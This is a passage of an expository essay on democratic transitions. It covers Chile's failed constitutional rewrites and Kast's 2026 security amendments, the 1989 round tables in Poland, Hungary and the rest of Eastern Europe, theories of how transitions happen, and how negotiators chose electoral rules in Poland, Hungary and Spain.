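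Party leaders kept tighter control of the second attempt. They fixed twelve principles in advance, and Congress appointed 24 experts to write a first draft, which won support from parties ranging from the Communists to the right. An elected council could then revise the draft by a three-fifths vote. The Republican Party won the May 2023 council election by a wide margin, and with the traditional right it held about two-thirds of the seats. Its leader, José Antonio Kast, had never wanted to replace the 1980 constitution. The council added a tax exemption for people's main homes, the rapid expulsion of irregular migrants, and wording that many lawyers thought would threaten the limited right to abortion. The left campaigned against the revised draft, and so in effect for keeping the constitution it had wanted to abolish.

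In both attempts to replace the 1980 constitution, the parties had chosen a supermajority rule to force left and right to agree, but one camp won enough seats to approve a text without the other. Voters, most of whom did not belong to that camp, then rejected its draft. The 1980 constitution remains in force, although it is now easier to amend. In August 2022, politicians who opposed the Convention's draft had supported lowering the thresholds for amendment, partly to assure voters that rejecting the draft would not end constitutional change.

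### What Kast's government has proposed

Kast has not proposed a new constitution since he became president. In August 2026 he sent Congress eight amendments on security. The most disputed would have let the president declare a new "state of exception" for up to 240 days without congressional approval, according to El Litoral's *Chile* (2026). ABC Color's *Polémicas reformas económicas y de seguridad marcan primeros seis meses de Kast* (2026) reports that the government could have used it to intercept communications and restrict movement and assembly. Álvaro Elizalde, a former interior minister, called the package "expressly illiberal" and warned that later governments could misuse a permanent power, El Mostrador's *Expresamente iliberal* (2026) reported. Kast himself had criticized the 2022 draft for lacking a balance of powers, according to Cooperativa's *Kast arremetió contra el sector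 de Jara* (2026).

Kast's constitutional reform package needed 29 of the 50 senators, which El Mostrador's *Kast rechaza retirar reforma constitucional y pone urgencia de 30 días* (2026) judged out of reach. The rules before 2022 would have required 30 votes for some chapters and 34 for others, but even with the lower threshold Kast needed opposition votes. Even senators of RN, which supports the government, wanted to drop the new state of exception. Kast offered to cut its initial period to 30 days but withdrew the package in October. By then, five senators from both sides had proposed a narrower amendment that would let the president declare the existing state of emergency when a grave threat to public order is imminent, as well as when it has occurred. In El Mostrador's *Nueva propuesta de reforma constitucional en seguridad* (2026), a columnist found this amendment less dangerous than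 Kast's version but doubted that Chile's trouble with organized crime came from its constitution.

The government has had more success with a law on political parties that it inherited from Boric. Proportional representation let many small parties into Congress after 2017, and the law would require a new party to recruit members in at least eight regions. The lower house passed it by 125 votes to 12 on 30 September, according to El Mostrador's *Reforma política heredada de Boric cierra su paso por el Congreso* (2026). Because it is an organic law, the 1980 constitution required the Constitutional Court to review it before Kast could sign it. Such reviews can still change legislation. On 2 October the court struck parts out of Kast's own economic reform, according to 24 Horas' *Megarreforma* (2026).

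In early December the Senate's constitution committee began work on a bill that would let soldiers check people's identities and search their bags and vehicles during a state of exception (Puranoticia's *Comisión de Constitución del Senado inicia discusión de proyecto*). Kast accused its chairman, Vlado Mirosevic, of obstruction. Mirosevic denied it, and the government itself said Congress had already passed five of its security bills, according to Meganoticias' *Kast emplaza al senador Mirosevic por proyectos de seguridad*.

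### A generation's delay or the price of peace

Critics of the settlement can point to how long its rules lasted. Chileans elected a centre-left majority in 1989, but the appointed senators stayed for 16 more years, the electoral system for 25 and the four-sevenths rule for 33. In that time, elected governments could not change the laws on education or the army without the consent of the dictatorship's supporters.

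Defenders answer that the guarantees kept those supporters from wrecking the new democracy. Country Studies argues that if the Concertación had tried to dismantle the constitution at once, the army would have resisted civilian rule far more and the right would have been more willing to conspire with the army. Montes and Vial add that some scholars were wrong to expect no stable democracy until the enclaves were gone, because politicians used the limited rights in the 1980 constitution to win more.

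The case for accepting the dictatorship's rules is strongest for the years when Pinochet commanded the army. His troop movements of 1990 and 1993 suggest that the danger was real, even if a coup would probably have failed. The case is weaker for later years. By 2005 the generals were no longer a threat, yet the two-seat electoral system lasted another decade because both coalitions had come to benefit from it. Uruguay's commanders had given up their formal powers without a coup, although they were in a weaker position than Pinochet.

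It is harder to say whether the delay caused the 2019 uprising. By then the most hated enclaves had gone, and Congress had been elected by proportional representation. But the private pension funds, one of the marchers' main targets, dated from the same years as the constitution, and governments had found them hard to change while the right could block reforms in the Senate. Congress finally passed a larger pension reform in January 2025, with votes from the traditional right. It raised employers' contributions and left the private funds in place.

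## Eastern Europe in 1989: speed of collapse and quality of the settlement

Chile's military rulers had prepared their constitution years ahead, but the communist parties of Eastern Europe had only months to protect themselves in 1989, and some had days. According to a saying that spread through the region that winter, the change took ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary, ten weeks in East Germany and ten days in Czechoslovakia. The Los Angeles Times (1989) printed a version on 17 December that included ten hours, or ten minutes, for Romania. Soldiers began killing demonstrators in the Romanian city of Timișoara the same day.

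The saying measures how long opponents struggled before the party gave way. The Japan Times (2009) counts Poland's decade from Pope John Paul II's first visit home in 1979 and the strikes of 1980. The settlement itself, from the party's first real concession to an election for every seat in parliament, took more than two and a half years in Poland and between four and nine months in the other five countries.

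### Poland: a pact that its first election undid

In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski crushed Solidarity, a trade union that claimed nearly ten million members, by imposing martial law. By 1988 his government wanted Poles to accept economic austerity but had little authority to ask for it, and strikes spread through the mines, ports and shipyards that year. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Introductory Essay*, Jaruzelski could not force the strikers back to work and lacked Moscow's support. Bozóki writes in *Introduction*, a comparison of the region's negotiations, that by that autumn the party leaders saw that the public would not accept their reforms unless the party recognized Solidarity.

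That need was Solidarity's main leverage, but neither side knew how much leverage it provided. McFaul's *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship* (2002) points out that Poland had seen no recent mass demonstrations or free elections from which to judge the opposition's strength.

The round table talks between Poland's ruling party and its opponents lasted from 6 February to 5 April 1989. Government negotiators wanted everyone to endorse a programme of national reform, while Solidarity wanted legal unions and real political competition. According to New Eastern Europe's *The Polish Round Table*, Solidarity's leaders at first regarded elections as a concession they would have to make to get the union legalized. They expected independent unions, rather than a few seats in parliament, to change Poland. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Solidarity Comes to Power*, they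 also had to avoid asking for so much that hard-liners would end the talks, or so little that their own members would feel betrayed.

*Roundtable Accords Signed* (1989), a CIA analysis of 6 April available from the Wilson Center, lists the terms. Solidarity, its farmers' union and the independent students' union became legal. Solidarity gained a national daily newspaper and a little uncensored time on radio and television, and may have given up the right to strike unilaterally for two years. Voters would freely elect a new 100-seat upper house, the Senate. In the lower house, the Sejm, the Communist Party reserved 38 per cent of the seats for itself, 22 per cent for its allied parties and 5 per cent for pro-government Catholics, leaving 35 per cent open to competition. The two houses together would elect a president for six years, who could dissolve parliament, veto laws and nominate or dismiss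 the prime minister.

The agreement reserved 299 of the Sejm's 460 seats for the party and its allies. That was a majority of the 560 members of the two houses combined, so they could elect Jaruzelski president even if Solidarity won every other seat. But they were eight votes short of the two-thirds of the Sejm needed to override the Senate, which gave Solidarity a chance to block laws. On the economy, the two sides agreed only on general aims, and the official union federation refused to sign the formula for raising wages in line with prices.

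CIA analysts reported that Poland's communist government expected to keep ultimate power through the presidency, the Sejm, the security services and the state economy. That depended on its allied parties staying loyal. In June Solidarity won every Sejm seat it could contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Jaruzelski became president in July by a single vote, and in August the allied parties changed sides. Tadeusz Mazowiecki, a Solidarity adviser, became prime minister, and the communists kept the defence and interior ministries only until the following summer.

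Some Polish opponents of communism boycotted the June election because they rejected the deal. *The elections of 4 June 1989*, by the Institute of National Remembrance, the state body that keeps the communist secret police files, still faults Solidarity for not taking power as soon as it won. That judgement benefits from hindsight. Soviet troops were stationed in Poland, and an observer recalled in *Index on Censorship* that even after the vote nobody knew whether Moscow would accept a non-communist prime minister.

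### Hungary: an opposition that united first

Hungary had no equivalent of Solidarity, and its opposition had grown out of small circles of intellectuals. The party, which had replaced its oldest leaders in May 1988, tried to negotiate with each group separately. On 15 March 1989 speakers at a huge demonstration in Budapest called on the opposition to unite. A week later eight organizations formed the Opposition Round Table at the invitation of a lawyers' association. They barred any group allied with those in power and gave every member a veto over joint decisions.

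Bozóki thinks that giving every group a veto held the opposition together, although it could have paralysed it, because each group had to ask whether its objection was worth destroying the common front. Members often abstained, or voted no but said they did not mean it as a veto.

Hungary's opposition refused to deal with the cabinet and insisted on negotiating with the party, since the constitution still named the party as the leading force of society. As a compromise, it accepted a "Third Side" of organizations close to the party, such as the official unions. The talks opened on 13 June, nine days after Poland's election. None of the participants had won a free election. According to the *Transcript of Opening Full Session of Hungarian National Roundtable Negotiations*, István Kukorelli, a lawyer on the Third Side, proposed at the first session that nobody question anyone else's legitimacy,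 because everybody's was debatable.

Bozóki (2000), in *The Roundtable Talks of 1989*, counted 573 negotiators in Hungary's talks. About 90 per cent were professionals, and lawyers held a majority on almost all the political committees. Only a tenth had engaged in even moderate opposition before 1989. Bozóki nevertheless denies that the talks were purely an elite affair, because the negotiators felt that the public was behind them. On 16 June some 250,000 people attended the reburial of Imre Nagy, the prime minister the communists had executed after the 1956 revolution. Crowds like this made it harder for the party to claim that the opposition spoke only for itself.

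On 18 September Hungary's ruling party and most of the opposition agreed on free elections and a rewritten constitution. The old parliament passed the new text in October. The negotiators had replaced most of the 1949 constitution in about three months, but they kept it formally in force and called the new text provisional in its preamble.

The party had also secured a clause putting the presidential election before the parliamentary one, when its reformist candidate, Imre Pozsgay, would still be far better known than his rivals. The Free Democrats and the youth party Fidesz refused to sign because of this clause, though they did not use their veto. They and their allies collected more than 200,000 signatures for a referendum. In November voters chose by a margin of about 6,000 to postpone the presidential election, and the party lost the main guarantee it had negotiated.

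### Czechoslovakia and East Germany: talks after the collapse

On 17 November 1989, police in Prague beat students at a demonstration. Within days, the playwright Václav Havel and other dissidents founded Civic Forum, Slovaks founded its counterpart, Public Against Violence, and crowds began filling the squares daily. The Communist Party's central committee rejected the use of force on 24 November. Three days later, millions of people stopped work for two hours around noon. The strike was too short to do much economic damage, but it showed the party that the workers had joined the students.

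Munck and Leff describe what followed as a cycle of demands, evasions, larger demands and grudging acceptance within about two weeks. The prime minister first offered a cabinet in which communists held 15 of 20 posts. The crowds rejected it, and the next cabinet, formed on 10 December, had a communist minority. One of its members, Ján Čarnogurský, had been in prison until late November and now helped supervise the ministry that ran the state police. On 29 December the communist-era parliament elected Havel president.

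McFaul writes that communists and street leaders never held cooperative negotiations, whereas Bozóki lists a Czechoslovak round table that was "partly decisive". Both accounts can be right if the strike forced the communists to give up power and the talks determined who would take their posts.

In East Germany the party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, in October, after huge marches in Leipzig, and opened the Berlin Wall on 9 November. The Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany that day. According to The New York Review of Books, it heard a panicky report about secession in the Baltic republics. A round table began in December and brought civic groups such as New Forum into government. It also commissioned a draft constitution, which leaders of the autumn protests helped to write, but by then many demonstrators wanted unification with West Germany. The parliament elected in March 1990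 set the draft aside, and on 3 October East Germany joined the Federal Republic under the West German constitution.

### Bulgaria and Romania: former communists win the first vote

Bulgaria's communists changed leaders before they faced a strong opposition. Younger party leaders consulted the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and on 10 November 1989 they removed Todor Zhivkov, who had ruled for 35 years. The party then held a round table with the new Union of Democratic Forces, renamed itself the Socialist Party and won the election of June 1990. Its majority dominated the drafting of the 1991 constitution, which was largely democratic but restricted minority organizations. Munck and Leff report cancelled local elections, accusations of fraud and the jailing of journalists in the years that followed.

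Romania's secret police had prevented any organized opposition from forming. Crowds in Timișoara and then Bucharest rose against Nicolae Ceaușescu, the army changed sides, and on 25 December a military tribunal had him and his wife shot. More than a thousand people died that month, most of them after Ceaușescu had fled the capital. The National Salvation Front, led by former party officials, took over the state and won the election of May 1990. Some dissidents had joined the Front before it became clear who controlled it. The Front held a round table, which Bozóki calls a facade. In June the Front's leader, President Ion Iliescu, thanked miners who had come to Bucharest and beaten protesters.

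### Whether speed harmed the settlement

The table compares the six settlements. The scores are Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 2024, out of 100.

| Country | Constitution | Former communists after the first open election | Secret police files | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Amended the old text; new one in 1997 | In opposition until 1993 | Officials had to declare past collaboration from 1997 | 80 |
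| Hungary | Provisional text of 1989; new one in 2011 | In opposition until 1994 | Screening of officials from 1994; limited access | 65 |
| Czechoslovakia | Kept the old text; two new ones in 1992 | In opposition | A 1991 law barred agents and senior party officials from many posts | Czech Republic 94, Slovakia 90 |
| East Germany | Adopted West Germany's in 1990 | In opposition | People could read their own files from 1992 | Germany 93 |
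| Bulgaria | New one in 1991 | In government | A commission began naming agents in 2007 | 78 |
| Romania | New one in 1991 | In government until 1996 | A 1999 law opened them slowly | 83 |

The speed of collapse alone explains little about the quality of the settlement. The regimes in Czechoslovakia and Romania both collapsed within weeks, but only Czechoslovakia removed its communists from power. Bulgaria and Romania adopted lasting constitutions early, partly because one party in each country had the votes to pass them.

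The speed of the transition probably did some damage in Czechoslovakia. The opposition kept the communist constitution because changing it would have delayed free elections. It let Czech and Slovak deputies veto amendments separately, so 31 deputies from either side of the 300-member parliament could block a change. The communists had never let parliament use this power independently, but freely elected deputies could. After Civic Forum and Public Against Violence broke up, no party had strong support in both republics, and the federation dissolved in January 1993. A longer negotiation in 1989 might have settled the constitutional question while the two movements still cooperated. But Czechs and Slovaks had quarrelled over the state's structure for decades, so a longer negotiation could also have stalled the transition.

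Poland's slower route did not produce a better constitution either. The round table had created a strong presidency for Jaruzelski, and Solidarity's leader, Lech Wałęsa, won it in a popular vote in December 1990. He could threaten to veto any constitution from a Sejm most of whose seats had been allocated under the 1989 bargain. His clashes with parliament continued after free elections, and Poland did not adopt a full constitution until 1997, two years after he lost office.

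What happened to the secret police files seems to have depended more on who controlled the interior ministry than on the pace of events. Poland's communist interior minister stayed in office for more than a year after the round table, and his officers destroyed many records. In Hungary, opposition parties revealed in January 1990 that the security service was still spying on them. East Germans began occupying secret police offices in early December 1989.

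How well the opposition was already organized helps to explain who took over, but not the speed of the transitions, since Poland had by far the strongest opposition and the longest transition. Czechoslovakia's dissidents were few, but Havel and his colleagues had worked together for years and could speak for the crowds within days. Romania had no comparable group, and former officials took power instead.

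Much of the difference in speed came from what people knew about whether the Soviet Union would intervene. The Poles negotiated before anyone had tested Gorbachev, and accepted restrictions partly for that reason. Hungary's negotiators could watch what happened in Warsaw. By November the Czechoslovak leaders had good reason to believe Soviet troops would not save them. Soviet withdrawal made later transitions faster, but it cannot explain why they ended differently, because all six countries benefited from it. Six cases are too few to separate these influences precisely.

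### Munck and Leff: who drives change, and how

After the events of 1989, political scientists had to ask whether their existing theories applied to Eastern Europe. Munck and Leff classified seven countries from South America and Eastern Europe under one scheme. They objected that Karl's distinction between elites and masses lumped together changes led by rulers and changes led by rival elites outside the regime. They asked instead whether the push for change came from the incumbent elite, from challengers or from both, and whether the challengers accommodated or confronted the old rulers.

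| Mode | How it worked | Cases | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform from below | Challengers worked within the rulers' rules | Chile | A restricted democracy |
| Reform through transaction | Ambivalent rulers could force challengers to negotiate | Brazil, Poland | Full competition, but clashes between president and parliament |
| Reform through extrication | Both sides wanted change, and rulers could bargain but not dictate | Hungary | Agreed rules and the fewest problems |
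| Reform through rupture | Challengers forced the rulers to capitulate | Argentina, Czechoslovakia | A clean break, with constitutional questions postponed |
| Revolution from above | Part of the ruling elite acted first | Bulgaria | Lopsided competition and mutual distrust |

In their account, the mode of transition affects democracy by influencing how evenly rival elites compete, which rules they write and whether the losers accept those rules. Rupture, for example, removes the common enemy that united the opposition, and its members become electoral rivals before they have agreed on a constitution, as happened in Argentina and Czechoslovakia. The two cases are useful evidence because the countries had little else in common.

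Three of the scheme's five modes each rest on a single country, and more cases might have exposed its weakness. Hungary, which Munck and Leff thought had the least troubling legacy, now has the lowest score of the six. They had written that legacies are not permanently fixed, which allows for this change but makes the theory harder to test. Przeworski had earlier doubted that the mode of transition mattered much for the institutions that followed. The mode may also reflect how strong each side was beforehand, in which case it is partly a result of the same conditions that decide the outcome.

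### McFaul: democracy where democrats held the upper hand

McFaul used all 28 postcommunist states to test the older theory that democracy comes from stalemate. He measured the balance of power by the first multiparty elections between 1989 and 1992 and counted a side as dominant if it won more than 60 per cent. He then compared this balance with each country's Freedom House category in 2000.

| Balance at the first election | Democracies | Partial democracies | Dictatorships |
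|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers dominant | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither side dominant | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Old regime dominant | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Nine of the 12 countries where the challengers dominated were democracies in 2000, compared with two of the nine where the balance was even. McFaul argues that the evenly balanced countries did worse because rivals of similar strength may each believe they can win. In Russia, negotiations between reformers and the Soviet government gave way to the failed coup of August 1991, and two years later President Boris Yeltsin used tanks against parliament. In Tajikistan, the ruling clan tried to restore its control in 1991 and 1992, and the war that followed killed about 50,000 people in its first year. Where one side was clearly stronger, it imposed its preferences, so the outcome depended on whether that side believed in democracy.

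McFaul's cases also conflicted with Karl's claim about mass actors, because mobilized societies produced many of the most stable democracies. He classed even Poland and Hungary as democracies imposed from below, because their pacts did not survive the first elections.

He overstates this for both countries. Munck and Leff show that the presidency created at Poland's round table outlasted the pact and delayed the constitution. Hungary's negotiators rewrote the constitution before the 1990 election showed how strong each side was. Poland's June 1989 election revealed the balance of power, but it was held only because the round table had agreed to it. Negotiation opened the regime in both countries, and the opposition's strength then decided which terms lasted.

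McFaul named two kinds of exception to his own argument. Armenia, Bosnia and Georgia had strong challengers but fell short of democracy, and all three fought over territory. Bulgaria and Romania became more democratic than the start of their transitions suggested, and he credited this to their hopes of joining the European Union and NATO.

Herbert Kitschelt raised a deeper objection, that the balance of power may be part of the outcome it is meant to explain. Countries with large democratic movements in 1990 already differed from those without them because of their history, wealth or location. McFaul answered that Poland had the same religion and nearly the same location a century earlier and did not become a democracy then, so deep conditions mattered only at a particular moment. That reply shows that timing was important, but not why Poland had Solidarity and Turkmenistan had nothing like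 it. McFaul left that question to further research. *The Missing Variable* (McFaul 2006) proposed the international system as the link between the southern and the postcommunist transitions.

Gans-Morse's *Searching for Transitologists* describes other critics, some of whom objected to the theories of transition and others to the word "transition", which they thought assumed a known destination. Haggard and Kaufman cite Thomas Carothers, who in 2002 criticized the belief that skilful leaders could get round structural obstacles. McFaul's table supports part of that criticism, since fewer than half of the countries that left communism had become democracies.

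The older theory may still hold where its conditions are met. In Spain in 1977, the main parties accepted private property, and most accepted the state's borders, so they could bargain over the rest. Russians in 1991 were also fighting over who would own the economy and whether the Soviet Union would continue to exist. McFaul observed that such stakes are hard to divide, which leaves two evenly matched sides with less to trade.

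## Electoral rules and first elections: bargaining without knowing one's own support

An electoral law is easier to bargain over than a border or the ownership of an economy, because negotiators can trade small changes in districts, thresholds and seats. But in a transition they usually have to bargain before any free election has shown how many votes each side can win.

### Majority rule for the confident, proportional rule as insurance

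Under majority rules one candidate wins each district, so a party that leads almost everywhere can take nearly all the seats. Proportional representation prevents this. Political scientists such as Stein Rokkan and Carles Boix have used this difference to explain why conservatives in much of Europe accepted proportional rules once workers had the vote, as Swedish conservatives did in 1907.

Suppose that two parties compete, and a negotiator thinks his own will win either 60 or 40 per cent of the vote. Proportional representation would give his party the same share of seats as votes. Majority rule might give it 80 per cent of the seats for 60 per cent of the vote, but only 20 per cent of the seats for 40 per cent of the vote. If he thinks the two results equally likely, his party can expect half the seats on average under either rule, but proportional representation guarantees it at least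 40 per cent. A cautious negotiator will therefore choose proportional representation. If he puts the chance of winning at three in four, he can expect 65 per cent of the seats under majority rule and 55 under proportional representation, which makes majority rule more attractive despite the risk.

The theory assumes that negotiators care mainly about seats. *Democratic Transition and Electoral Choice* (2013), on Hungary and Poland, makes a similar assumption about the old rulers and argues that they should not be expected to choose proportional rules for the sake of stability. Czechoslovakia fits this assumption less well. Civic Forum was heading for a landslide in early 1990 and still accepted proportional representation, partly because its leaders wanted other parties in parliament and partly because the republic had used it between the wars.

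### Poland: a majority rule chosen by the weaker side

The round table had reserved 65 per cent of the Sejm for the communists and their allies, so the voting rule mattered most for the other 161 seats and for the new Senate, where most provinces elected two members. A candidate needed more than half the votes to win in the first round on 4 June 1989, and a run-off followed if too few candidates reached that mark. Hayden, who interviewed many of the negotiators, reports in *The Collapse of Communist Power in Poland* that Solidarity won about 70 per cent of the vote and the government side about 25. Yet Solidarity took all but one of the seats it contested.

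The communists had proposed the majority rule themselves, partly because voting for party lists would have meant recognizing Solidarity as a rival party. They had also misjudged their support. General Jaruzelski told Hayden, "We were used to winning the election no matter what!" When the official polling agency asked in January 1989 whether the party served society well, about 26 per cent answered yes or "rather yes". In the late 1980s around 30 per cent of people approached for such polls refused to answer, and many who did answer doubted that the polls were secret. The prime minister, Mieczysław Rakowski, recalled seeing polls in May that gave the government side 14 per cent and Solidarity 40. He had assumed that the undecided would vote for the government.

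Several people had warned the party's leaders about using majority rule for the Senate. Stanisław Gebethner, a constitutional lawyer on the government side, proposed electing the Senate proportionally in 13 large districts. A member of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, told him the idea was academically interesting, but that the party's provincial secretaries expected to win under majority rule. Andrzej Werblan, a former Politburo member, wrote to Rakowski on 17 March recommending the proportional system that Poland had used before the war, which he thought would give the party about 30 senators. Jerzy Wiatr, a party sociologist, suggested letting each voter choose only one candidate in a two-seat province, so that the party's candidate might win a seat by coming second. But with 70 per cent of the vote against 25, Solidarity could still have won both seats by dividing its supporters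 evenly between two candidates, much as a list in Chile could take both seats by doubling its rival's vote.

Whether the party leaders' choice was reasonable depends on what they expected. Werblan recalled that they counted on 50 to 60 per cent of the vote and 64 senators, which would have made majority rule the right choice for them. Janusz Reykowski, who led the government side in the political talks, remembered expecting around 30 per cent, but he also recalled that support for Solidarity had seemed no higher and that the party hoped its well-known candidates would do better than the party itself. These accounts come from interviews held years after the defeat, when everyone had reason to say they had foreseen it.

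The party made a further mistake with the "national list" of 35 leading figures, including Rakowski, all of whom ran unopposed. Voters crossed out the names they did not want, and each candidate needed half the votes to win. Solidarity's broadcasts showed people how to cross out names, and 33 of the 35 lost. The law provided no second round for them, so the authorities changed the rules before the run-off to fill the empty seats. Solidarity's leaders accepted the change because leaving the seats empty would have broken the agreement.

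Kaminski (1999), in *How Communism Could Have Been Saved*, calculated what would have happened under the single transferable vote, which Ireland uses. Voters rank candidates in districts with several seats, and votes a candidate does not need pass to the voters' next choice. A group with just over a fifth of the voters is sure of one seat in a district of four, because no more than four candidates can each have more than a fifth of the votes. On Kaminski's figures, this rule would have given the communists seats roughly in line with their vote, and Solidarity would have accepted it. He suggests that the power-sharing agreement might then have survived.

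If Solidarity had won 70 per cent of the free seats in the Sejm instead of all of them, it would have had about 113. The Communists' two allied parties, which changed sides in August, had 103, so the three together would have had about 216 seats, short of the 231 needed for a majority. Solidarity could still have formed a government by winning over some of the pro-government Catholics, who had 23 seats. But the allied parties might not have changed sides if the result had been less humiliating for the Communists.

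Kubiak (1997) rejected an earlier version of Kaminski's argument in *Dlaczego w 1989 roku zdecydowano się na ordynację większościową*. Kubiak, who had taken part in the round table on the government side, wrote that both sides had wanted majority rule. It suited Solidarity because people were voting for "Wałęsa's team", whoever the candidates were. He also wrote that the negotiators meant the law to be used only once and left the next one to the new parliament, and that nobody can calculate what else would have changed along with the seats, such as events in Moscow and Berlin. His last point is a fair limit on Kaminski's title, since the communists had lost three-quarters of the voters whatever the rule. It does not affect the narrower finding that they chose one of the worst rules available to them. General Czesław Kiszczak, the interior minister who ran the talks, agreed with Kaminski that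 the party could have had any rule it liked. He also claimed that any other rule would have guaranteed victory, but no ordinary rule turns a quarter of the vote into a majority.

The parties that came out of Solidarity later made a similar mistake. In 1991 Poland elected the Sejm by a very proportional system, and 29 groups won seats. Before the 1993 election parliament introduced a threshold of 5 per cent for parties and 8 per cent for coalitions. The right was divided among many small parties and missed the thresholds, so about a third of all votes went to parties that won no seats. The former communists and their old allies in the peasant party won two-thirds of the seats with 36 per cent of the vote. *The "Revival of Communism" or the Effect of Institutions* (Kaminski, Lissowski and Swistak 1998) uses simulated elections to show that the former communists would not have won under the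 1991 law, or against a united right.

### Hungary: a law that mixed everyone's preference

Hungary's negotiators had to satisfy the ruling party and five parties from the Opposition Round Table, all of uncertain strength. According to the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, the older parties, such as the Social Democrats and Christian Democrats, wanted proportional voting by county lists, as in 1945 and 1947. The ruling party at first preferred single-member districts, where its local figures were better known than any candidate the new parties could field. But in the summer of 1989, opposition candidates won by-elections in such districts.

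Under Hungary's electoral law of October 1989, 176 of the 386 deputies came from single-member districts with a second round, up to 152 from county lists, and at least 58 from national lists that compensated parties for votes that had elected nobody. Parties needed 4 per cent of the list vote to win list seats. Gallagher and Mitchell, in *The Politics of Electoral Systems*, describe the system as designed to keep roughly the same six parties in parliament, and in 1990 these six won nearly every seat. The districts favoured the largest party, the Hungarian Democratic Forum, which won 42 per cent of the seats with 25 per cent of the list vote. The Socialists, as the ruling party now called itself, won 11 per cent of the vote and 33 seats, most of them through the lists, although they had originally preferred districts.

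Benoit and Schiemann (2001), in *Institutional choice in new democracies*, asked whether Hungary's negotiators knew which electoral rules would help their parties. They compared each party's position with the number of seats it could expect under each proposal. With minor exceptions, parties backed the rules that favored them, and when they learned something new about their support, they tended to change their positions accordingly.

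The compromise protected six parties from one another as long as none of them dominated. In 1994 the Socialists won 54 per cent of the seats with 33 per cent of the vote, and they formed a coalition although they had a majority. In 2010 Fidesz won 68 per cent of the seats with 53 per cent of the vote, more than the two-thirds of seats it needed to change the constitution and the electoral law alone. It replaced the 1989 law the following year.

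### Spain's decree of March 1977

Adolfo Suárez's government wrote Spain's first electoral law alone and issued it by decree, within limits set by the Law for Political Reform. The law gave the left the proportional representation it had demanded and Alianza Popular the extra weight for rural provinces that the government had promised it in 1976. Every province received two deputies plus one for each 144,500 inhabitants or remaining fraction above 70,000. Soria, with about 100,000 people, elected three deputies, and Madrid, with more than 4 million, elected 32.

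The decree used the d'Hondt method, which divides each party's votes by one, two, three and so on, and gives the seats to the highest results. Suppose four parties win 45, 30, 10 and 8 per cent in a province with three seats. The highest results are 45, 30 and 22.5 (half of 45), so the largest party gets two seats and the next gets one. The rule was proportional in Madrid and Barcelona, but most provinces were small, and in much of the interior, where Suárez expected to do best, it was close to a majority system.

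| Party | Vote, 1977 | Seats (of 350) | Vote, 1982 | Seats (of 350) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union of the Democratic Centre (UCD) | 34.4% | 165 | 6.8% | 11 |
| Socialists | 29.3% | 118 | 48.1% | 202 |
| Communists | 9.3% | 20 | 4.0% | 4 |
| Alianza Popular and allies | 8.2% | 16 | 26.4% | 107 |
| Popular Socialists | 4.5% | 6 | – | – |
| Main Catalan nationalist list | 2.8% | 11 | 3.7% | 12 |
| Basque Nationalist Party | 1.6% | 8 | 1.9% | 8 |

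Óscar Alzaga, a jurist who helped to draft the decree, later said that polls had given Suárez's future party, UCD, 36 or 37 per cent, and that the drafters had sought a rule that would turn this into an absolute majority. UCD won 34.4 per cent and fell 11 seats short. The drafters had overestimated its support by about two points, a much smaller error than that of Poland's communists, who had wrongly expected to win.

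The decree helped whichever party came first, which by 1982 was the Socialists. They had little reason to change it. The Basque and Catalan nationalists also had little reason to, because their voters live in a few provinces and they lose nothing from small districts. The constitution of 1978 made the province the electoral district, and a 1985 law kept almost everything else in the decree.

### Whether negotiators guess too badly for strategy to matter

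Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman objected to this whole line of explanation in *Strategic Fools* (2005). A party can choose the electoral rule that will win it the most seats only if it knows roughly how many rivals it will face, how people will vote and how the rule will turn votes into seats. They argued that parties in Europe knew too little about these things after the First World War and again after 1989, so their choices often worked against them.

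Poland is their best case, but ignorance alone does not explain it. "They did have expertise. I told them," Werblan said of his old colleagues. Kaminski offers another reason for the party's carelessness. The party overestimated its support, and on that estimate the different rules would have produced much the same result, so its negotiators had little reason to put much effort into the choice.

The objection fits Hungary and Spain less well, because Hungary's parties could learn from by-elections and Spain's government had useful polls. Negotiators in Poland, Hungary and Spain all tried to choose rules that would help them, but their success depended on the information they had and were willing to believe. The Polish communists, for example, did badly under rules they had expected to help them. The theory therefore explains the negotiators' aims better than it predicts the results.

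### First elections: surprise, moderation and the party system

O'Donnell and Schmitter expected founding elections to surprise the rulers who called them, favour moderate parties and set the party system for years.

First elections can surprise rulers, who may misjudge their strength, as in Przeworski's liberalization game. Poland is the clearest example. In Spain, however, Suárez came close to the result he wanted, and the surprised party was Alianza Popular, which won 16 seats and whose leaders had governed under Franco. The former communists of Bulgaria and Romania won their first elections. They did not need accurate polls because their opponents had little organization outside the large towns.

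Moderates did well in Spain, where UCD and the Socialists together won 64 per cent of the vote and the Communists and Alianza Popular together won less than 18. In Poland, voters backed the opposition's moderates but rejected the regime's. The national list included several of the men who had brought the party to the round table, and voters crossed out almost all of them. The Polish vote was closer to a plebiscite on communism than to a choice between degrees of change, so the regime's soft-liners lost along with the rest of their side.

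The claim about the party system has held up worst. UCD began as an alliance of small parties around Suárez's government. After he resigned as prime minister in 1981, its liberals, Christian democrats and social democrats fought over divorce, schools and the leadership, and many left for other parties. In October 1982 it lost 157 of its 168 seats, and it dissolved a few months later. The party system settled at that election, the third, instead of the first, and the Socialists and Alianza Popular, later the People's Party, dominated Spanish politics for more than thirty years.

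Solidarity split within a year and a half of its victory, when Wałęsa ran for president against Mazowiecki, then prime minister. Mazowiecki finished behind Stanisław Tymiński, an unknown businessman who had returned from Canada. Mazowiecki's new party came first in the 1991 parliamentary election with only 12 per cent of the vote.

Civic Forum won about half the Czech vote in June 1990 and broke up the next winter. The finance minister, Václav Klaus, took its right wing into the Civic Democratic Party, which won the Czech election of 1992. The Civic Movement, which many former dissidents joined, fell below the 5 per cent threshold that year and lost its seats in parliament. Opposition movements can split once they lose their common enemy, so a first election can show how many people want the regime gone without showing which parties they will support afterwards.

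### Why party systems born later stay more volatile

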